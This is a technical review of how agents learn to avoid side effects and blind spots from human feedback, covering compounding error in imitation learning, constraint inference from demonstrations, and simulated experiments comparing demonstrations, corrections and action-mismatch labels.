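The improvement comes from counting errors by run instead of by step. A run in which the agent never disagrees with a consistent expert is identical to an expert run. The probability of at least one disagreement is therefore the same whether the agent or the expert is in control, and switching between them adds no error. The expected loss is at most R times this probability. When T = 100, a 1% chance of disagreement at each step allows a loss of 100, while a 1% chance over a whole run allows a loss of only 1. The T²ε bound still holds for a given ε. Foster and colleagues show that,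 under their assumptions, the agent can learn to keep its error per run small.

These results depend on assumptions about the expert and the agent's policies. If the agent uses a separate policy for every time step, with nothing shared between them, the number of demonstrations needed grows with T² again. The same is true in the worst case if the expert's choices vary randomly. If the candidate policies do not include the expert's, the remaining error can again be multiplied by the length of the task.

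The experiments by Foster and colleagues meet the condition on candidate policies because the expert and the imitator are neural networks with the same architecture. With the total reward held to a fixed scale, longer runs did not noticeably increase the loss in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. But the loss rose with length in a task where the agent had to close brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complex policy.

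States the expert never visits can still hurt an agent's performance, even under favourable assumptions. In another of their constructions, an agent could tell from one state which of two policies the expert follows, but the expert never goes there. An agent that deliberately visits this state identifies the right policy after a few runs. Neither DAgger nor an agent that learns only from demonstrations seeks the state out, so both can have a loss proportional to T/n.

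In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) find a much worse case, in which a deterministic expert takes continuous actions. They prove that the agent's error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, relative to its error on the expert's states. An error that grows by 10% per step, for example, is about 13,800 times as large after 100 steps. The kind of guarantee that Foster and colleagues use can't be obtained here, because a program can copy a choice between left and right exactly but can only approximate a steering angle.

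This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away on their own. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The agent cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Each expert's behaviour keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would imitate the experts poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the demonstrations well must therefore destabilise one of the two systems.

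In a simulation of such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing random noise, did better, and better still when it committed to several actions at a time. Sending random commands or none at all caused larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy, because the system settled by itself.

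The exponential growth is a worst case. The walking task used by Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, but it showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the expert's behaviour is smooth and stabilising and the demonstrations are spread widely enough over states. But if the system itself can be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

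The disagreement is therefore mostly about which assumptions fit real tasks, and the favourable assumptions fit human demonstrators poorly. People do not always act the same way in the same situation. They also notice things missing from the agent's state, and Spencer and colleagues note that an agent with partial information may be unable to represent the expert's policy. Varied starting positions help by spreading the data over more states, but acting inconsistently in the same position makes the policy harder to learn.

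### What people choose to show when they teach

People who know they are teaching may behave differently from people who are just doing a task, and this could fill some of the gaps in demonstrations. Ho, Littman and colleagues tested this in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), using two online experiments with 60 participants each. They excluded three participants in total because of missing data.

In the first experiment, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. The other group, the teachers, earned a bonus based on how well a partner who didn't know the goal performed after seeing their moves. Several routes to a goal could be equally short, but some made it clearer which goal the participant was heading for. On the trials where the researchers predicted a difference, the teachers took the clearer route an average of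 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

The second experiment is closer to learning about side effects. The grid contained orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or "dangerous". Participants who were only doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. Those who were teaching passed through several kinds of safe tile, stayed on safe coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and circled back and forth where two safe colours met. An inverse reinforcement learning program, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, recovered the values of the tiles more accurately from the teachers' routes than from the other participants' routes.

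Teaching thus produced more evidence about what was safe, but a learner still had to infer which colours were dangerous from the teacher's avoidance of them. Every dangerous colour carried the same penalty, so the experiment didn't test whether people can show degrees of harm. *Show or Tell?* (2020) suggests that this may be difficult. In a cooperative teaching game, demonstrations were less likely than language to convey nuanced information, though they were more robust when teacher and learner perceived the situation differently.

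This evidence has little to do with safety in the ordinary sense. The "danger" in the second experiment was a loss of two points, worth four cents. Ho and colleagues did not ask anyone to demonstrate a near miss or a recovery from a mistake, and the partners meant to learn from the demonstrations were people, not robots.

A teacher who circles over safe tiles to show that they are safe could even mislead an agent that relies on action mismatch. On an open grid where every step carries the same penalty, at least half the moves in any closed loop lead away from the goal, and the agent's primary policy would never make them. Each of those moves is therefore a mismatch, and the agent records its own harmless action as harmful.

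## What penalty does the agent assign where it has no feedback?

A learned penalty function assigns a penalty to every state and action, including those nobody has judged. The agent needs these penalties because it plans by adding them up over whole routes, and most routes include some states without feedback. The penalty for such a state comes from an assumption built into the learning method.

In the random forest of Saisubramanian and colleagues, each tree sorts states into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests on their features, then predicts the average label of the training examples in the group. Every possible state falls into some group, so the forest always predicts a penalty, even for states without feedback. Its predictions also stay within the range of the labels. If no label exceeds 5, the forest cannot predict a penalty of 10.

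Some methods treat an action as safe until someone reports harm. Others forbid whatever the expert did not do, or extend each label to all states with the same features. A single method can combine these approaches.

### Safe until someone reports harm

Anand and Saisubramanian's algorithm starts by marking every action in every state as safe, because the agent has no prior knowledge of side effects. An agent that receives no feedback therefore follows its primary policy.

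Assuming a penalty of 0 where there is no feedback is reasonable if harm is rare and the states without feedback are typical of the rest. Suppose 5% of all state-action pairs have a penalty of 10 and the others have none. Predicting 0 everywhere gives an average squared error of 5. The best constant prediction, 0.5, gives a slightly lower error of 4.75, while predicting 10 everywhere gives an error of 95.

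But the pairs without feedback may not be typical. When a careful person gives the demonstrations, harm can be much more common among these pairs than in the room as a whole. If half of them are harmful, predicting 0 for them all gives an average squared error of 50, and predicting 5 would halve it. Corrections are less prone to this problem because the primary policy ignores harm.

The predicted penalty also depends on whether the initial marks count as training data. Suppose a room has 100 rug cells and a person has reported harm in 5 of them. A classifier trained only on the reports predicts that rugs are harmful. A classifier trained on all 100 marks has 95 safe examples and 5 harmful ones with the same surface, so it predicts that rugs are safe. Anand and Saisubramanian describe their training labels as derived from the feedback, which would avoid the problem, but their pseudocode trains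 the classifier on the table that held the initial marks.

### Forbidden unless the expert did it

If careful people avoid harmful places, then a place missing from their demonstrations is somewhat more likely to be harmful. Constraint inference uses this idea. The agent is given the reward for the task and observes an expert. It then looks for constraints, which are bans on states, actions or features of the environment, under which the expert's behaviour is the best way to earn that reward.

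*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. The expert takes the longer way over the upper bridge because there is a lion on the lower one. The agent's simulator has no lion, but the agent can infer from the detour that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

Unlike the action-mismatch rule, this reasoning accounts for what the expert gave up. The expert's choice needs explaining if they took a detour around a rug, but not if they only picked between equally long corridors.

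An early method, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), generates trajectories that would have received more reward than the expert's and assumes that each one breaks an unknown constraint. It then searches for a set of unsafe states consistent with both the assumed violations and the safe demonstrations. Usually many sets fit, and different combinations of rewards and constraints can also explain the same behaviour. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this ambiguity is why such methods generally assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data.

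Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations. They assume that the expert follows a trajectory ξ with probability

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z,

where R(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory and Z is the sum of e^R over all trajectories that the constraints allow. This is the maximum-entropy model. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, it matches the average features of the expert's behaviour and is otherwise as random as possible. A new constraint removes trajectories from Z, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint is the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

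Suppose that only three routes lead to the robot's goal and each move costs 1. The route over the rug takes 20 moves. The left-hand and right-hand routes take 24 moves each and do no harm. The expert always goes left. Without constraints, the rug route is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as either detour, so the left-hand route has a probability of 1.8%. Banning the rug raises this to 50%, and banning the harmless right-hand route as well raises it to 100%. The agent therefore fits the demonstrations best by banning everything the expert did not do. Scobee and Sastry note that this always happens if the search can ban any set of state-action pairs.

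To avoid banning harmless routes, Scobee and Sastry add one ban at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability, and stop when the next ban would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is −log of the probability of the left-hand route. The rug ban improves it by 3.3 and the right-hand ban by 0.69. A threshold of 1 would correctly ban only the rug, whereas 0.1, the value they use in their main examples, would also ban the harmless right-hand route.

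More varied demonstrations would also solve the problem, because one run along the right-hand route shows that the route is allowed. If the expert chooses between the two detours at random, the chance that the demonstrations include only one of them is 1 in 4 after three runs and about 0.2% after ten.

Scobee and Sastry's experiments show the same pattern. On a 9 by 9 grid with simulated demonstrations, the share of false bans fell with more demonstrations and rose with a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the bans could fit the data closely and still include many false ones. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and banned three cells outside it.

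The method also missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right-hand corner, so an expert would rarely have made that move even without the ban. With a stopping rule, then, the method forbids only those unvisited places where an unconstrained agent would often have gone, and treats the rest as permitted.

Later methods favour small sets of constraints in other ways. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an objective that weighs the fit against the number of constraints. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of bans with a neural network that gives each state-action pair a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Training raises the values of pairs in the expert's trajectories and lowers those of pairs in the agent's own trial runs, while an extra term pushes values towards 1. All of these terms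 are sums over pairs that the expert or the agent visited, so the value of any other pair depends on how the network generalises.

Bans that are too broad may go unnoticed until the task changes. Anwar and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to stay out of a region behind its starting point. Their method and a comparison method adapted from imitation learning both matched the expert's performance. They then transferred the learned constraints to a robot that moves in a circle and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. With the comparison method's constraints, the new robots never entered the forbidden region but earned less reward than robots that ignored constraints. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the comparison method had banned too many state-action pairs. With the constraints from their own method, the new robots still matched the expert.

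Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* why learning from one task encourages broad bans. A learner usually acts with some randomness during training, so it has some chance of reaching every accessible state. The constraint that best separates the learner from the expert therefore bans every state the expert did not visit. They instead learn a single constraint from experts who do several tasks in the same environment. If one task leads down the left corridor and another down the right, the constraint cannot forbid either. They report that in simulated control tasks this method found constraints that would be hard to learn from one task.

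The penalty remains undetermined in places that no task requires the agent to visit. Kim and colleagues point out that if two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, there is no clear way to choose between them. They prove that demonstrations can identify a constraint up to its scale, but the proof assumes as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. On a 15 by 15 grid with four moves, that is 900 policies. Each expert must also have given up some reward to respect the constraint. They therefore aim for an agent that does at least as well as the expert in both safety and reward on the demonstrated tasks.

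*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the agent knows what the experts were trying to achieve. Suppose an unknown rule limits the average number of steps per run on a doormat. One safe demonstrator averages 0 such steps and another averages 4. A policy that follows each demonstrator on half of its runs averages 2, so it must also be safe. The method allows only mixtures of this kind, calculated over all the features that matter for safety.

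They prove that every policy in this set is safe if costs are linear in the features, and that no larger set has the same guarantee. For any policy outside the set, some combination of rewards and constraints would explain all the demonstrations and make that policy unsafe. A designer who insists on a guarantee from safe demonstrations alone therefore has to forbid every policy outside the set.

Kim and colleagues object that an agent restricted to mixtures of earlier behaviour cannot meaningfully generalise and may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that the expected loss approaches zero as the number of demonstrations grows, if the experts are optimal and their goals come from the same distribution as the new tasks. But the number of demonstrations their bound requires grows with the number of corners of the true safe set, which is typically of order n^(d/2) for n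 constraints and d features. With ten constraints and ten features, there would be about 100,000 corners. In Lindner and colleagues' driving simulations, their method learned safe behaviour that transferred to new tasks, whereas methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often performed poorly and learned unsafe policies.

They also show that a single penalty, added to the rewards of two tasks, cannot always reproduce a limit that the tasks share. A small penalty for each step on the doormat may be enough when crossing it saves little time, but the penalty must be larger when crossing saves a lot. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling the learned constraint separately for each task.

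### Alike if the features match

Methods that learn a penalty from labels also rely on the assumption that states with the same features cause the same harm. Ramakrishnan and colleagues similarly assume that blind spots correlate with features the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

Where this holds, a few labels are enough. In one of Anand and Saisubramanian's tests, a robot crossing a simulated city damages any grass it drives over, and does more damage where there is a puddle. Surface and puddle form only three valid combinations: concrete, dry grass and grass with a puddle. One accurate label for each would determine the penalty everywhere on the map. The box-pushing robot's penalties carry over from rug to rug in the same way. Feedback from a single, unrepresentative route can therefore be enough if the route includes every combination.

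For some harms, position is the right feature. When Anwar and colleagues transferred their constraint to the circling robot, they trained it on position alone, because the other entries in the state were specific to the four-legged robot. Position suited this constraint because it was a forbidden region.

An agent can underestimate the worst harm if its feedback omits one combination of features. In the driving test of Saisubramanian and colleagues, a car splashes water if it drives fast through a puddle. The penalty is 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. Speed, puddle and pedestrian are yes-or-no features, so there are eight combinations. Suppose the feedback accurately labels every combination except driving fast through a puddle near a pedestrian. The largest label is then 5, so no random forest trained on this feedback can predict more than 5 for the missing case.

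If a feature takes a value that never occurred in the feedback, the predicted penalty can be arbitrary. Suppose the agent has labels for bare floor (penalty 0) and rug (penalty 10) but none for painted floor. Many programs need numbers as inputs, so the designer gives each surface a code. If the codes are 0 for bare floor, 1 for rug and 2 for painted floor, a decision tree separates the two labelled surfaces at 0.5. Painted floor falls on the same side as rug, so the tree predicts a penalty of 10. If the codes are instead 0 for painted floor, 1 for bare floor and 2 for rug, the tree splits at 1.5. Painted floor then falls on the same side as bare floor, and the tree predicts 0.

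| Model | How the designer codes the surface | Predicted penalty for painted floor |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Bare 0, rug 1, painted 2 | 10 |
| Decision tree | Painted 0, bare 1, rug 2 | 0 |
| Straight line | Bare 0, rug 1, painted 2 | 20 |
| Straight line | Painted 0, bare 1, rug 2 | −10 |
| Random forest | A separate yes-or-no feature for each surface | About 5 |

The feedback is the same in every row. A straight line through the two labels can even predict a negative penalty, which would reward the robot for pushing the box over paint.

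Separate yes-or-no features remove the arbitrary order of the codes, but the prediction for paint still depends on which feature a tree tests. No training example is painted, so no tree tests for paint. Tests for bare floor and for rug separate the labels equally well. A tree that tests for bare floor groups paint with rug and predicts 10, while a tree that tests for rug groups paint with bare floor and predicts 0. If each tree's test is picked at random from these two, the average prediction is about 5, which is the penalty for mild harm, although nothing in the feedback suggests that paint causes mild harm.

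Agreement among the trees is not evidence that the prediction is correct either. With the first coding in the table, almost every tree in a forest splits at 0.5, so hundreds of trees would predict 10. An agent that treats disagreement among its models as a sign of uncertainty would then have no reason to be cautious.

The experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues use numeric codes of this kind, with 1 for the severely harmful surface, 2 for the mildly harmful one and 3 for the harmless one. If the feedback never included the severe surface, the forest would predict a penalty of 5 for it, because its code is next to that of the mild surface. If the severe surface had the code 4 instead, the forest would predict 0, because the nearest code would be that of the harmless surface. Random queries are unlikely to miss a surface because they eventually reach them all, but feedback from a few similar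 routes could easily miss one.

### When the distinguishing feature is missing

Even a state with plenty of feedback can get the wrong penalty if the agent's representation leaves out the feature that determines the harm. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles, so an ambulance looks to it like any other big white car. Driving on is acceptable when the other vehicle is an ordinary car but not when it is an ambulance, so the agent attaches conflicting labels to the same observation.

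A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average penalty across states it can't tell apart. Suppose it can't distinguish ambulances from big white cars, and one in 50 of these vehicles is an ambulance. If driving on past an ambulance has a penalty of 10 and driving on past a car has none, the model predicts 0.2 for both, which is too high for a car and far too low for an ambulance. More feedback only makes the estimate of 0.2 more precise.

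The average penalty also depends on where the feedback came from. Near a hospital, one big white car in five might be an ambulance, and the same model would predict a penalty of 2. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using the expected penalty when one state stands for several real situations, but this must be calculated from how often each situation occurs where the agent will operate. Feedback from another neighbourhood gives the wrong frequencies, and the agent cannot correct them because it cannot distinguish the situations.

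Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a severe case of this in their driving simulation by removing both the puddle and the pedestrian from the car's state. That left speed as the only feature for predicting the penalty, so driving fast could have a label of 0, 5 or 10. The forest could assign only one penalty to driving fast, whether the road was dry or a pedestrian was beside a puddle. The agent became worse at avoiding harm, as the box-pushing robot had without its surface feature.

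Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not average the labels, because one real situation in which the agent's action is unacceptable is enough to make a blind spot. So no number of "acceptable" labels can prove that an observation is safe. If one big white car in 500 is an ambulance, 100 independent encounters have an 82% chance of producing only "acceptable" labels.

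## How much does the way feedback is collected change what the agent learns and does?

The kind of feedback an agent learns from can determine whether it avoids harm, but the feedback that gives the most accurate predictions doesn't always lead to the safest behaviour. The main evidence comes from two sets of simulated experiments, one on blind spots (Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2018, extended in 2020) and one on side effects (Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2022). Both used a program in place of a person, so the researchers could collect several kinds of feedback on the same task and compare the results.

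### Two games with a hidden danger

In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen while fruit falls from the top. It observes the positions of the paddle and the fruit. In training, all the fruit is good, and the reward increases as the paddle gets closer to it. In the test version, which represents the real world, the left half of the screen works as before, but some of the fruit in the right half is bad. The agent should move away from bad fruit, and it loses 100 points if the paddle is directly underneath.

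On a screen 20 columns wide, an agent three columns from the fruit earns 17 points if the fruit is good and 3 if it is bad. An agent directly underneath earns 20 points if the fruit is good and loses 100 if it is bad. The agent can't tell the two kinds of fruit apart, so it learns to move towards all fruit, which creates blind spots.

In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. The bird can fly upwards or do nothing and fall. It earns 10 points for passing a pipe and loses 10 for crashing, and in training it earns another 0.1 whenever it flies high. In the test version, some pipes are copper, but the agent can't observe what a pipe is made of. Copper pipes near the ground can cause strong winds. At these pipes the bird earns 0.1 for flying low and loses 100 for flying high.

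The strict oracle accepts only the best action. The lenient oracle rejects only the worst 5% of possible mistakes in Catcher and the worst 30% in Flappy Bird.

They compare five kinds of feedback: two that use randomly chosen states, two that use demonstrations, and correction. In each pair, one has the oracle judge the agent's action directly, and the other only shows the agent whether its action matches the oracle's.

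Expectation maximization combines conflicting labels for the same observation and estimates what share of all observations are blind spots. A random forest then predicts which observations without feedback are blind spots.

With action-mismatch labels from random states, this procedure found blind spots much better than a majority vote, which classified most observations as safe because acceptable labels were far more common. With demonstrations and a lenient oracle, the procedure did no better than the majority vote.

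### Where the states came from mattered more than false labels

Ramakrishnan and colleagues measure how well the model predicts blind spots with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). Precision, P, is the share of predicted blind spots that are real, and recall, R, is the share of real blind spots that the model predicts. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and near 0 if either precision or recall is near 0. The table gives the results for Catcher, separating observations with feedback ("seen") from those without ("unseen").

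| Feedback | Strict oracle, seen | Strict oracle, unseen | Lenient oracle, seen | Lenient oracle, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, direct judgement | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, action mismatch | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, direct judgement | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, action mismatch | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
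| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

The clearest test of sampling bias compares feedback on random states with feedback on states from demonstrations. The oracle judges the agent's actions directly in both cases, so the judgements are equally reliable and only the source of the states differs. On unseen observations, switching from random states to demonstrations lowered the score from 0.994 to 0.453 with a strict oracle and from 0.700 to 0.152 with a lenient one.

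False labels did much less damage. On random states, replacing direct judgements with action mismatch left the strict score almost unchanged, at 0.993, and raised the lenient score to 0.833.

The comparison has two weaknesses. A demonstration has both correlated states and a different visitation distribution, and the comparison can't separate their effects on the drop. Each kind of feedback also reaches different states, so the unseen observations differ from row to row, and those left over after demonstrations may be harder to classify.

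The scores for demonstrations are low even on observations that have labels. This may be because good and bad fruit in Catcher look the same to the agent. A good demonstrator stands under good fruit and keeps away from bad fruit, so the observation "directly under a fruit" appears in the demonstrations only when the fruit is good. All its labels are therefore "acceptable", which makes a dangerous observation look safe.

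With a strict oracle, corrections scored about the same as demonstrations, because the oracle redirects the agent as soon as it departs from the best action, which keeps the trajectory close to a demonstration. The lenient oracle steps in only when the agent is about to make a serious mistake, so the agent gets nearer to the danger first. Labels from states near the danger raised the score for corrections to 0.520, more than three times the score for demonstrations with direct judgement.

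With a lenient oracle, reviewing the mismatches in demonstrations made predictions worse. The review removed false labels but also left very few "unacceptable" labels. The procedure then underestimated how common blind spots were, and the score on unseen observations was 0.152, compared with 0.274 without the review.

### Why false alarms can protect an agent

Ramakrishnan and colleagues then tested how well the predictions guided behaviour. The agent follows the policy it learned in training unless the model predicts a blind spot. In that case, the agent asks the oracle for the best action and takes it. The table shows the results in Flappy Bird and the share of decisions on which the agent asked for help.

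| Agent | Strict oracle, reward | Strict oracle, asks | Lenient oracle, reward | Lenient oracle, asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, direct judgement | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstrations, action mismatch | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

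With a lenient oracle, corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, although the agent asked for help on only 14% of decisions. Action mismatch closed 39% of the gap, and the agent asked for help on 23% of decisions. With demonstrations and direct judgement, the agent did worse than if it had never asked, even though the labels were more accurate.

The difference arose in the opening states, where the demonstrator flew low and the agent would have flown higher. The lenient oracle accepted this small deviation. After the review, the model classified the opening states as safe, and the agent didn't ask for help. It flew high, into states with large penalties and no demonstrations.

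An agent that relies on action mismatch labels the same deviation unacceptable, so it asks for help early and the oracle tells it to fly low. The lenient oracle would have accepted the deviation, but the label keeps the bird away from the danger that follows.

The same thing happened in Catcher. Action mismatch marked states far from bad fruit as blind spots because the demonstrator moved away from the fruit where the agent would have moved closer. When the agent asked for help in those states, the oracle sent it further away. After a review, those states counted as safe, so the agent approached the fruit and reached a region where it had no labels.

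This explains why direct judgement didn't help in Flappy Bird, but not why it did worse than never asking. Occasional help may have kept the bird in the air for longer, giving it more time to collect penalties, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not test this. An agent that never asks behaves the same whichever oracle is available, and its two scores differ by only 2.6 points, so chance in the test runs alone is unlikely to explain the 57-point shortfall. However, differences between trained models could add more variation, and the published table has no error margins.

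The strict results also suggest caution about small differences. A strict oracle rejects every action except the best one, so reviewing mismatches should change few labels. Yet demonstrations with a review scored 47 points higher than demonstrations without one. Most of that gap must come from how the procedure combines labels, or from chance.

The F1 score can understate the benefit of tolerating false alarms because it gives equal weight to precision and recall. Suppose 50 of 1,000 states are blind spots. One model flags 50 states, 25 of them correctly, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Another flags 400 states, including all 50 blind spots, so its precision is 0.125, its recall is 1 and its F1 is only 0.22. Yet an agent using the second model would ask for help in all 50 blind spots, 25 more than with the first.

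Reward is also an incomplete measure because these experiments don't penalize the agent for asking for help. An agent that always asked would score best, which would make the learned model pointless. False alarms are also useful only if they occur in states that lead to danger and the agent responds by asking someone competent. In Flappy Bird with a lenient oracle, the agent got more reward and asked for help less often when it learned from corrections than from action mismatch.

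### How successful corrections hide the danger

Corrections did less well in Catcher. With a lenient oracle, they gave a better F1 score than action mismatch but a lower reward, although the agent also asked for help less often. The oracle had steered the agent away before it got close to bad fruit, so the agent had no labels from the most dangerous positions. When a test game began near one of those positions, the model didn't classify it as dangerous and the agent didn't move away.

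To check this explanation, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent collect labels while following its own policy, with nobody redirecting it. The agent then reached the dangerous positions, received labels there and earned a much higher reward in later tests. Outside a simulator, this would mean letting the agent cause the harm it is supposed to learn to avoid. As a remedy, they propose extending each "unacceptable" label to the states that would probably have come next.

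Action mismatch earned more reward than corrections in Catcher, but less in Flappy Bird. The ranking depends on whether the agent can meet a danger without first passing through a state that the feedback marked as unacceptable. An agent that approaches the danger gradually gets a warning when it passes the point where the oracle used to step in, but an agent that starts beside the danger does not.

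### Why a worse demonstrator can improve predictions and reduce reward

The demonstrators so far always took the best action. The 2020 paper also includes a demonstrator who picks at random among the acceptable actions, and an agent whose policy is suboptimal because its training in the simulator was cut short. The table gives the results for Catcher with demonstrations, action mismatch and 50,000 labels.

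| Demonstrator | Agent's policy | Accuracy of combined labels | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal in simulator | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 28.8% |
| Random acceptable actions | Optimal in simulator | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15.4% |
| Optimal | Suboptimal | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51.2% |
| Random acceptable actions | Suboptimal | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9.0% |

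With the fully trained agent, switching to the random demonstrator almost doubled the accuracy of the combined labels and raised both F1 scores, but the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7.

The accuracy improved because the random demonstrator made safe states look more alike. With an optimal demonstrator, states in the left half of the Catcher screen have no mismatches, because the demonstrator and the agent always agree there. In the right half, safe states and blind spots both have some mismatches. The procedure sorts states into two groups with no preset meaning. It separates the states with no mismatches from all the others, which puts many safe states in the same group as the blind spots.

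A demonstrator who acts at random produces mismatches everywhere, but more in blind spots. The procedure can use this difference to separate safe states from blind spots if it has enough labels. When labels are few, the two rates of mismatch are hard to distinguish, and the optimal demonstrator gives better accuracy.

The reward fell because the program bases its cutoff for predicting blind spots on the estimated share of states that are blind spots. With the random demonstrator, that estimate was too low, so the program set a high cutoff and the agent asked for help about half as often. The reward declined further as the feedback budget grew, because the procedure's confidence in its labels rose while its estimate of the share fell.

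The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, supports this account. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen blind spot higher than a randomly chosen safe state, so guessing would give 0.5. It was 0.96 with the random demonstrator and 0.6 with the optimal one. With the random demonstrator, the model had ranked the states well but set the cutoff in the wrong place. When the researchers supplied the true share of blind spots, the agent taught by that demonstrator earned much more reward than the one taught by the optimal demonstrator.

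The optimal demonstrator's advantage in reward was thus partly accidental, because its data led the model to mistake many safe states for blind spots, which made the agent cautious. The effect was stronger for the undertrained agent, which often disagreed with the optimal demonstrator in safe states, asked for help on more than half of its decisions and earned the highest reward in the table.

However, the two agents' rewards are not strictly comparable. An undertrained agent sometimes fails to move towards fruit, which happens to be right when the fruit is bad, so it loses less even if it never asks.

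Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that performance was better with both imperfections than with either alone. In their table, this is true only of the accuracy of the combined labels. With both, F1 on unseen observations was lower than with either alone, and the reward was 17.7, well below the 53.9 that the undertrained agent earned with an optimal demonstrator.

### Learning to avoid side effects on a grid

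In the 2022 experiments by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent uses what it has learned to change its own plan instead of asking for help. The tasks are box pushing and driving, each tested on five 15 by 15 grid maps. In both tasks, the penalty for harm is 5 if mild and 10 if severe. The car can avoid splashing water by slowing down, which raises the penalty for each move from 1 to 2.

The experiments varied the limit on feedback queries to the simulated person, up to 7,000, and set a separate limit on exploration runs. They averaged the harm over 100 trials and compared each agent with one that knew the true penalties and one that ignored side effects.

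When harm was avoidable, corrections needed the least feedback. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced harm within 500 queries. Lenient approval did less well because it recorded no penalty for mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more of them did not always reduce harm.

These worlds were easy to learn from random queries. The penalty model for box pushing uses only two features, pushing (two values) and surface (three values), so it has six combinations to learn. If a harmful combination makes up 5% of all state-action pairs, 500 random queries will include about 25 examples of it, and the chance of missing it is less than one in a billion.

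The largest query budgets were also high for worlds this small. A 15 by 15 grid has 225 cells. If the robot has four moves and is either pushing the box or not, a map has 1,800 state-action pairs, fewer than the 7,000 queries in the largest budget. Good results from random queries on such a map are weak evidence that they would work on a task with millions of states.

Demonstrations contained too few examples of harm, and they could also show a route longer than the slack allowed. If the slack is 4 moves and the demonstrator takes a 10-move detour, the agent learns about a safe route it isn't allowed to use and has to choose among shorter routes with few or no labels.

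Strict approval was one of two methods whose results changed when every route to the goal did some harm. It became less effective because it records the same penalty of 10 for mild and severe harm. For example, if one route crosses six mildly harmful cells and another crosses five severely harmful ones, the true penalties are 30 and 50, but the agent predicts 60 and 50 and takes the second, more harmful route.

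Demonstrations, by contrast, now matched the other methods. Saisubramanian and colleagues don't explain why. It may be because the demonstrator also had to cross harmful surfaces, so the demonstrations included states they would otherwise have left out. It may also be because even the best agent caused some harm, which leaves less room for methods to differ. The researchers tested this condition only in box pushing, since the car can always avoid harm by slowing down.

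Whether feedback is good enough can also depend on the planning method. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested an adapted version of an earlier method, which subtracts a weighted penalty for harm from the task reward. It performed poorly at every budget when the penalties were learned from random queries, but did much better with the true penalties, sometimes coming close to the best possible result.

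### Coverage matters along the routes the agent might take

Saisubramanian and colleagues also mapped how often each kind of feedback came from each part of the state space in the driving task with avoidable harm, after 7,000 queries for human feedback or 100 runs of exploration. Methods that choose states at random covered the most of the state space and the three exploration strategies covered the least, but agents using those strategies still learned to avoid harm within a reasonable number of runs. In box pushing with unavoidable harm, exploration did as well as random queries.

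Their explanation is that exploration stays near the primary policy, and the agent often needs the states there for its task. Slack strengthens this argument because it limits how far the new plan can depart from the old one. Suppose a robot has to cross an empty 15 by 15 grid from one end of the middle row to the other, 14 moves away. With a slack of 2 moves, about 14% of the shortest path's length, it can never go more than one row from the middle, so it can use only 45 of the 225 cells. Labels from the other 180 are useful only for what the robot can learn from them about similar cells.

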